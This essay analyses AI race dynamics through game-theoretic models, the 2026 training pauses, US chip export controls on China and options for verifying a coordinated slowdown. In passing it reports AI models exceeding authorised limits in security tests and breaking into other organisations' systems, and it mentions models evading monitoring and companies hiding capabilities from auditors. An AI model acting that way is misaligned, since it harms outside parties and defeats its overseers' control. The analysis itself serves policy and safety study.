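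A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it given the others' choices, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each team then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But if it wins, a disaster is *ε* more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

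Adding teams therefore reduces safety, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose from a risky victory. In other versions of the model, teams know their own capability or everyone's. The next table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, at maximum enmity (*e* = 1) when capability can count for twice as much as skipping precautions (*μ* = 2).

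| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because teams can see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts precautions. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader cuts precautions if the runner-up is close behind. But if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the danger, because a weak team is then less likely to win. At low enmity, public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest.

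Reducing enmity always lowers the chance of disaster. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, halving enmity cuts that chance from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects, which is close to Hassabis's old plan for taking the last steps together.

The model supports part of the argument against slowing down alone. Only the winner's precautions count, so a careful team that loses does not make the winner's AI any safer. But the model leaves out much of what the CEOs were discussing. Its teams choose only once, so they cannot respond to a rival slowing down. They all have the same enmity towards one another, whereas Amodei was far more worried about China than about Hassabis. One team's safety research does not help the others, and the race has a single winner. Armstrong and colleagues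 acknowledge several of these simplifications and say that a model could include changes over time and different levels of enmity.

### Grace's objections to the arms race comparison

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, doubts that companies or countries have good reason to race at all. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares three simple games. In her arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player with more weapons takes the other's ten units. In what she calls the suicide race, everyone loses ten units if anyone builds. In a game between the two, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the arms race goes ahead as before. These are the payoffs for one player:

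| | Nobody builds | You build alone | Your rival builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arms race** | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| **Suicide race** | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| **50% chance of destruction** | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Building is always the better choice in the arms race and never in the suicide race. The game between these two is an assurance game, in which each player does best by doing what its rival does. But holding back is the better choice only if a player is more than 80% sure that its rival will too, because holding back alone leaves it so much worse off.

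With these payoffs, which Grace says are made up, building is always best if the chance of destruction is below 45% and never best if it is above 90%. If destruction meant losing 100 units instead of ten, the 45% threshold would fall to about 8%, which is below some estimates from people at the leading companies. Calling AI development an arms race therefore requires assumptions about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

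Grace also tried a model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed, and one side's safety work helps the other. In one example, your rival puts everything into speed, and AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom. Half the benefit of your safety work reaches your rival, but working only on safety leaves you no chance of winning. Your best choice is still to work only on safety, because making your rival's AI safer is worth more than your chance of winning. If the rival uses the research, this contradicts the premise that one company slowing down alone would make the world no safer. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and offers them mainly to show that the answer isn't obvious.

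In a 2023 essay for Time, she pointed out that the winner of an AI race could be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might sprint too, and less carefully. She added that what is good for a company may not be good for society. It may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters a lot to investors and researchers who want money or fame. Company executives might therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even if humanity is not, which weakens her objection as a guide to what companies will do.

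AI companies are racing, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race without good reason. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If she is right, the companies' speed is not evidence that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, since they may have misjudged their situation.

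Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar case about countries. They argue that the pro-racing view, which they set out as a prisoner's dilemma, overestimates what the winner would gain and underestimates the risks, many of which would fall on the winner too. They accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. Grace similarly concedes that if you know your rival has misjudged the game and is racing anyway, it may not make sense to hold back in the hope that it will follow. She also recommends talking to the rival.

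The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) have since reached a similar three-way result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model in which companies can respond to each other over time. Each of two firms chooses a speed from zero to a maximum and can change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety. If it is high, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing is not.

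Their formulas also show how much danger purely selfish firms would tolerate. Let *g* be the speed of safety as a share of the maximum, and *k* the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both race. Keeping pace with safety is as profitable as racing only if racing carries a disaster rate of at least (1 − *g*)*k* a year. With invented figures of *g* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25, or about a 22% chance of disaster every year. The firms tolerate this much risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about harm to others would hold back more readily, and both CEOs say they care about such harm.

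The newer model also leads to a different conclusion about how firms' knowledge of each other's progress affects a race. In the 2013 model, a team that learned about its rivals could use the information only to decide how much risk to take. In the newer model, firms can change speed in response, so a firm has less to gain from speeding up openly because its rivals will soon do the same. Companies often have more capable models in-house than the public has seen, and Fudenberg and Koh find that such secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

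### The training pauses of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had exceeded authorised limits during security tests and accessed other organisations' computer systems. Both companies then stopped some of their training, though no agreement required it.

In a statement on 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the statement came out. Smaller training runs and work on products continued, and this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for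 two weeks*.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company had paused the higher-risk parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and had since resumed most of that training. Anthropic had also accepted delays before the summer's incidents. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to fix faults in them. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

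These pauses partly counter Amodei's "can't", because OpenAI, a leading company, stopped part of its training for two weeks and still released a model that put it at or near the front. OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. Its next model, Astra, was "delayed a certain number of weeks", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). But when OpenAI released it in September as GPT-6 Astra, Axios reported that people hailed it as a "generational leap".

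However, two weeks is only 0.4% to 1.3% of the three-to-nine-year delay to AGI that Amodei wished for at Davos. A customer may wait a few weeks for a better model but leave if the wait lasts a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes both companies as trying to look serious about safety without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable rival. Freedman told Axios that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts lasted.

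The pauses are also weak evidence of how a company behaves when it slows down and its rivals do not. They came within a few weeks of each other, and both companies had their own faults to repair. A company whose models are breaking into other people's systems has good reason to stop and fix the problem, so slowing down may be its best choice whatever its rivals do. That situation is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. By contrast, a company that slowed down only to give society more time would bear the disadvantage itself while everyone shared the benefit. Google DeepMind was not one of the companies that paused.

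Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic similarly said that coordinating the pace of the whole field, unlike putting safety before speed inside one company, would require government and industry to work together.

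The timing of the announcements shows that the companies were far from that kind of coordination. Days before OpenAI's statement, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, and it did not describe its own partial pause until most of the training had restarted. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had spoken publicly about his company's pause by the end of July. If OpenAI had been waiting for a sign that Anthropic would slow down too, Anthropic's public statements would have wrongly suggested that it would not.

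## Amodei's case for withholding chips from China

At Davos, Amodei said competition from abroad was the reason nobody could commit to a slowdown lasting years. His remedy was for the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. The later pauses, in summer 2026, lasted weeks and involved only American companies.

### The argument step by step

Amodei said that America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and would develop it first if only the United States slowed down. He thought a joint slowdown would be very hard to enforce, so he argued that the United States should slow its rivals without their consent by refusing to sell them chips. That would leave only the competition between him and Hassabis, which he was confident they could settle.

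Amodei's case depends on China being unable to make enough good chips itself, a claim he made not on stage but six days later in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as writing that China is "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI will very likely fall within those years. Anthropic had been making the case for some time. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The word "controllable" is important because China also needs engineers, electricity and data, which Washington cannot withhold.

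The January essay also explains why Amodei treats China differently from Google DeepMind. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked China second to the United States in AI and thought it the country most likely to take the lead. He wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." A Chinese lead would be a reason for him to keep developing AI only if he cared which country led or thought Chinese developers were less careful.

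At Davos, Amodei spoke as if a chip ban would remove China from the contest altogether. By September 2026 he was making a more modest claim. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as writing that his proposed measures would slow China enough to widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". This is more plausible, though it means China would still be competing.

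### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Minton Beddoes asked Amodei about the US administration's case for selling chips to China, which she understood to be that sales would tie China to American supply chains. On this view, sales earn money for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and take customers from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. They also leave Chinese developers dependent on hardware that the US government could later cut off.

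Amodei said that such reasoning might suit a technology like telecoms. In the World Economic Forum transcript, he compares the chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would profit. In his analogy, an official could point out that Boeing had made the casings and declare that the United States was winning. He added that the United States had taken many steps against China that were more aggressive than withholding chips but, he thought, much less effective.

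His point is that market share is the wrong measure of success if the product is dangerous enough. Whether AI chips are that dangerous depends on how powerful AI becomes and how soon, so the comparison with nuclear weapons illustrates his forecast but doesn't support it. The comparison is also inexact, because a nuclear weapon is ready to use on delivery and has no peaceful use, while chips have many, and training a frontier model takes a great many chips and skilled engineers. China already has such engineers and some chips of its own, so a ban could delay its progress but not prevent it from getting the technology. A closer parallel would be selling uranium centrifuges to a country that already had some.

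QOSHE's *The China AI panic misses what history keeps teaching us* (2026), a column answering Amodei, argues that technology bans rarely slow China down and often speed it up. That is a reason to doubt that a ban would work, but the administration's plan has a weakness too, because China's dependence on the chips gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to stop the sales one day, and chips already sold would keep working.

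### The export rules

An overview from Fudan University in Shanghai describes how the first Trump administration restricted particular firms and transactions, and the Biden administration expanded these measures into a broader system. From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and the US Commerce Department would refuse applications by default.

On 13 January 2026, a week before the Davos session, the department relaxed this policy for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, saying it would judge applications case by case. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, exporters had to certify that American customers would not go short, and China could receive no more than half the volume sold in the United States. The department kept its presumption against Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell chips.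 Trump had announced the change in December, saying that the US government would receive 25% of the proceeds. When Minton Beddoes described the American approach as going as fast as possible while selling chips to China, she was talking about limited sales of older chips under a week-old rule.

The United States still had export controls in December 2026. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), published in August, lists restrictions on advanced chips, chipmaking and cloud computing services. Amodei urged Washington in September to strengthen the controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei wanted to block sales to China of powerful chips and the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote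 access to data centres outside China. Remote access lets Chinese companies rent powerful chips in other countries instead of importing them.

### How far behind China is

Hassabis said at Davos that Chinese technology was just months behind, Bloomberg Government reported. Later evidence mostly supports him. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026). That month Anthropic also said its Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026).

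The gap in chips seems to be wider. Amodei estimated in January that China was several years behind in producing them in quantity. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, said that democracies had a "substantial" lead in it, and urged America and its allies not to squander it. Anthropic wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to stress China's shortage. But the state newspaper China Daily, which opposes the controls, also accepts that Washington can restrict chips and chipmaking equipment, though it argues that openly shared algorithms are much harder to contain.

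Despite a shortage of chips, however, Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier. Asia Society notes that the gap narrowed while the United States was tightening its controls. The controls may still have slowed China, since its companies might have advanced even faster with all the chips they wanted. Amodei could also reply that compute will matter more once AI systems do most of the research, because a company with more chips can run more of these systems. The United States' current lead in compute could then widen its lead in models.

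### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei described the United States and China as moving at a similar pace, yet he hoped that the United States could get far enough ahead to slow down. These views are compatible, since one country can be ahead while both move at the same speed. If China keeps its present pace whatever the United States does, the United States can delay AGI by no more than the length of its lead before China gets there first.

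On Asia Society's figures, that lead is two to three months. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His question at Davos implied a delay of three to nine years. The "slightly slower pace" Hassabis wanted would be easier to sustain. If that meant going 10% slower, a three-month lead would last two and a half years.

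To delay longer, the United States would have to slow China down too. Suppose the United States is two years from AGI and China is two years and three months away. The table shows how much controls would have to reduce China's average pace for the two countries to reach AGI at the same time.

| Extra time the United States takes | Time China would have to take | Reduction in China's pace |
|---|---|---|
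| 1 year | 3 years | 25% |
| 2 years | 4 years | 44% |
| 3 years | 5 years | 55% |

At Davos, Amodei did not estimate how much a chip ban would slow China, so it was unclear from his argument how long a delay the ban would allow.

The controls may also stop working before the delay is over. Amodei expected his measures to widen the lead over three to five years, and he forecast that AGI would arrive within that time. If development slowed to Hassabis's timeline, as Amodei wished, AGI might take ten years, and by then China could be making the chips it needs. Withholding chips is therefore less useful on the long timeline he would prefer than on the short one he fears.

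In a related criticism of Anthropic's May paper, the ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that controls may speed up the growth of an independent Chinese chip industry and of supply chains that future controls cannot reach. It argues that these drawbacks matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to have a major effect.

### Copying and smuggling

Chinese developers can also learn from American models without buying American chips. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused them of "aggressive, malicious" distillation efforts, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies used the technique, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report.

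How much distillation has helped is uncertain. Anthropic blamed it in July for how quickly Chinese rivals were catching up, according to Seth. China Daily instead credits the rapid progress of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, to iteration, open-source collaboration and large-scale use in industry. Neither source is neutral. If Anthropic is right, a chip ban would still leave Chinese companies an important way to catch up. Amodei's September proposals did cover distillation, along with the theft of model weights.

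But distillation also weakens Amodei's reason for not slowing down. To the extent that Chinese companies progress by learning from American models, as Anthropic says they do, their progress would slow if American companies slowed down. Copying helps a company catch up much more than it helps it overtake.

Smuggling is another problem for a ban. Amodei asked for a crackdown in September, which suggests he thought smugglers were evading the existing controls, and a stricter ban would give them more customers. But smuggling would also support his claim that China is short of chips, since buyers would have little reason to take legal risks for Nvidia chips if Huawei's were as good and as plentiful.

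Parekh (2026) observed in his investors' newsletter on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed with Amodei about China all year. Nvidia would lose sales under a ban on selling chips to China.

### The contest between American companies

Even a perfect chip ban would leave OpenAI, Meta and xAI competing at the frontier with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Amodei did not explain why he left them out. He may have been using himself and Hassabis as shorthand for companies in democracies. But the omission makes an agreement to slow down look easier to reach than it is, since two people who know each other can come to an understanding that five companies might not.

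Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, questions the emphasis on China. She writes that Silicon Valley's leaders often say China leaves them no choice but to race, while the years since ChatGPT suggest that the strongest pressure comes from one another. If she is right, a chip ban would remove the reason Amodei gave for racing but not the stronger pressure from competition within Silicon Valley.

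In September, on the day Amodei published his essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed his call to slow down, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). But he was less confident in the essay than he had been at Davos. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies in democratic countries were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI.

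### Beijing's response

If the United States holds back chips and then proposes a joint slowdown, Beijing may see both as ways to keep China behind. A state-run newspaper, not a Chinese official, called Amodei's proposal a Cold War tactic. Several press reports in September attributed the dismissal to China itself, which seemed to confirm that Beijing saw the proposal this way.

The newspaper, *Global Times*, published a commentary on 13 September, the day after the essay appeared. The Chinese text survives in a Beijing Daily reprint, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), or "Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script". English-language reports translated the last phrase as "Cold War playbook", and The Straits Times used "Cold War tactic" in its headline. The Decoder, a Western outlet, had already made the comparison in June in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like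 a Cold War playbook*, an article about an earlier essay.

The official response was milder. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. In the state news agency Xinhua's report, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he also calls on all parties to jointly promote open and inclusive development. He does not mention the Cold War or reject a slowdown outright. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* conflated the two responses, attributing both "fearmongering" and "Cold War playbook" to Beijing.

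Stan reports that the Commerce Ministry reacted more harshly, calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But the Associated Press links the ministry's criticism to the accusations about distillation that American agencies had made days earlier, so the Foreign Ministry's statement is more reliable evidence of what officials thought of the essay.

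The *Global Times* commentary objects mainly to the order of Amodei's plan. In its account of the essay, the United States would first cut off China's supplies to widen the gap, and then negotiate a joint slowdown on its own terms. The commentary accepts that AI could escape human control and calls this a problem for all humanity, but argues that excluding China from the industry would make it more likely. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

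Amodei could reply that controls give the United States something to bargain with. In return for chips, China might accept limits that outsiders could check. Without such an offer, a joint slowdown would require China to accept staying behind the United States. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised this difficulty with the Associated Press, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to frontier compute.

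Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agrees with Amodei about export controls but argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. A government can restrict chips without announcing that it wants a decisive lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the advantage Amodei wants. China might put more money into its own chips and models, which would undo some of the benefit.

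Other critics in the *Global Times* report accused Amodei of self-interest. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that cheap, open Chinese models were competing with Anthropic's closed ones and that Amodei wanted to protect his company's advantage. Amodei stands to gain if his Chinese competitors have less compute. But Anthropic also gave up customers in September 2025, when it stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies worldwide, as Chhabra told the Senate. Whether the controls would work does not depend on Amodei's motives, but those motives affect how Chinese readers receive a proposal from him to slow AI development.

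In September, *Global Times* called the American slowdown proposal an attempt to contain China, while Trump called it a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). These reactions show how easily each side can present a slowdown as the other's scheme. They do not prove that chip controls made Beijing less willing to slow down, because Chinese state media might have attacked an American proposal even without the controls.

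Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, gave much the same reason for carrying on as Amodei had. In a blog post that Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu wrote that if he slacked off or held up his company's training, other companies' models "would develop all the same". He said he had no choice but to join the arms race, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

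## What an enforceable slowdown would have to measure and verify

At Davos, Amodei ruled out slowing down because an agreement with rivals abroad would be very hard to enforce. To enforce one, the parties would need a quantity to limit, a way to check whether everyone kept to the limit, and a penalty for anyone who broke it.

The less likely inspectors are to catch cheating, the larger the penalty has to be. In the prisoner's dilemma between two companies, a penalty of slightly more than one point is enough to deter racing if inspectors catch every violation. If they catch a violation with probability *q*, the penalty has to be more than 1/*q* points, which is more than four points if they catch one violation in four.

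Between countries, the most likely penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing again. Suppose a one-year agreement is worth 3 points a month to each side. A side that races in secret gets 4 a month, and both get 1 once the cheating is discovered and the agreement collapses. A side that cheats for *m* months before discovery gets 4*m* + (12 − *m*) points over the year, compared with 36 for keeping its word, so it gains by cheating only if it stays undetected for more than eight months. But this assumes that the head start is worthless afterwards. Anthropic warned in its 4 June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that a developer that carried on while others paused "could inherit the lead". If cheating did give a lasting lead, inspectors would have to discover it much sooner.

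### Limits on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Outsiders can check it more easily than most other quantities, because the operations require chips, electricity and buildings. But researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of operations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a rule that President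 Trump later revoked. Some of the leading models of 2026 would have fallen below that threshold if the rule had still been in force.

A rough calculation shows how much a freeze on training compute would achieve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If, for illustration, the compute used in the largest training runs grows threefold a year, then "effective compute", the product of the two, grows 18-fold a year. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each factor's share can be calculated: ln 3 + ln 6 = 1.10 + 1.79 = 2.89. Freezing compute removes the 1.10, which is 38% of the total, and leaves the 62% that comes from algorithms.

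If AGI were two years away at the full pace, it would be about three years and three months away under a freeze on training compute. Slowing to Hassabis's timeline, which Amodei asked about at Davos, would mean cutting the pace by 60% to 90%, more than the freeze would achieve by itself.

The true cut could be larger than 38%, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, and developers would miss some of those larger-scale gains under a freeze. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% at 10²⁰ operations but fourfold at 10²⁵. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress. The cut would instead be only 23% if AI systems took over research and doubled the logarithmic rate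 of algorithmic progress, to 36-fold a year.

Limiting the compute that companies spend on research, including the experiments they run to find better methods, could also slow progress in algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so such a cap could be powerful, but it would require a definition of research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. The simplest one would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety and product work, and would rather count harmless work by mistake than let capabilities research through. Inspectors would then have to check that the work companies claim under each exemption qualifies.

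### Limits on measured capability

Companies could instead limit how capable their models become, regardless of how they achieve that capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

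Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge amount of text. The model's loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its pretraining loss is the average over many tokens of text it has not seen before. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this loss, so lower is better for both. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

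OpenAI published pretraining loss figures for 13 of its models to support the proposal, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, developers would reach a limit set 0.1 below the current loss in less than eight months, rather than the four and a half years it would have taken at the old rate. Negotiators could therefore set a limit that seemed far off and still not have agreed on how to check it by the time developers reached it.

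OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, so other companies could not run the same test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily. Companies have a reason not to share their results, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

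Kaplan welcomed the proposal but listed three drawbacks of using loss as the limit. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

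Those scores have their own problems as a basis for a treaty. Anthropic adapted them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the group behind the index, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A rival government could not check them without seeing the tests. Developers also cannot test a model's final capability until they have built it, whereas they can watch loss fall during training and stop in time.

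Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could easily make its loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite, so its measured loss is infinite even though it may be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they would need access to the training data and algorithms to find subtler ones. They might also have to train a model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

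The third drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

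Larsen and colleagues worry about that too, since it would create an overhang. They think current pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the limit because it would gain some time and give companies a standard they could later extend. This is a reasonable defence of a first step among companies acting in good faith, but it is less reassuring about a rival that wants to cheat.

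### The share of research done by AI

Kaplan wants to track how much AI speeds up AI research, along with models' overall capability after training and their ability to evade monitoring. The first is closest to AI systems building AI systems, which Amodei called the thing to watch. But companies can measure this speedup in ways that give very different results.

Anthropic's June post contains three examples. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had increased their output about fourfold, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

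Even an accurate measure of AI's share of the work would not show how fast research was progressing. If AI did 80% of the work ten times as fast, and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed, the work would take 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of the original time, so research would go about 3.6 times as fast. Anthropic had already found that human work could limit the overall speed when code review became a bottleneck. An agreement that capped AI's share at 80% could therefore allow very different rates of progress, depending on how fast AI did its part.

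Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the share, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how each company divides its compute. Anthropic wants independent evaluators to check such figures from inside each company. In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

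An early attempt at independent verification showed how difficult it is. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclosed the redactions. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Under an international agreement with similar redactions, Anthropic and a Chinese company would each have to accept the evaluators' verdict on the other without seeing why they had reached it.

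### Release dates and waiting periods

Anyone can see when a company puts a model on sale, so verifying release dates requires no inspectors. But delaying a release doesn't stop the company's own researchers from using the model to build the next one.

In November, Amodei proposed an internal "waiting period" during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, so a rule that covered only significant improvements would probably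 cause shorter delays.

Delaying one training run would slow development much less than barring engineers from using a new model for research, but outsiders could confirm the delay more easily. In Lifland's model, a six-week delay to a pretraining run, with research continuing as normal, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

### The conditions for Anthropic to join

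In the June post, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research and policy arm, wrote that they wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that safety research and social institutions could catch up. For this to work, several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions. Each would need to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what triggered a pause, what ended it and who ruled on disputes.

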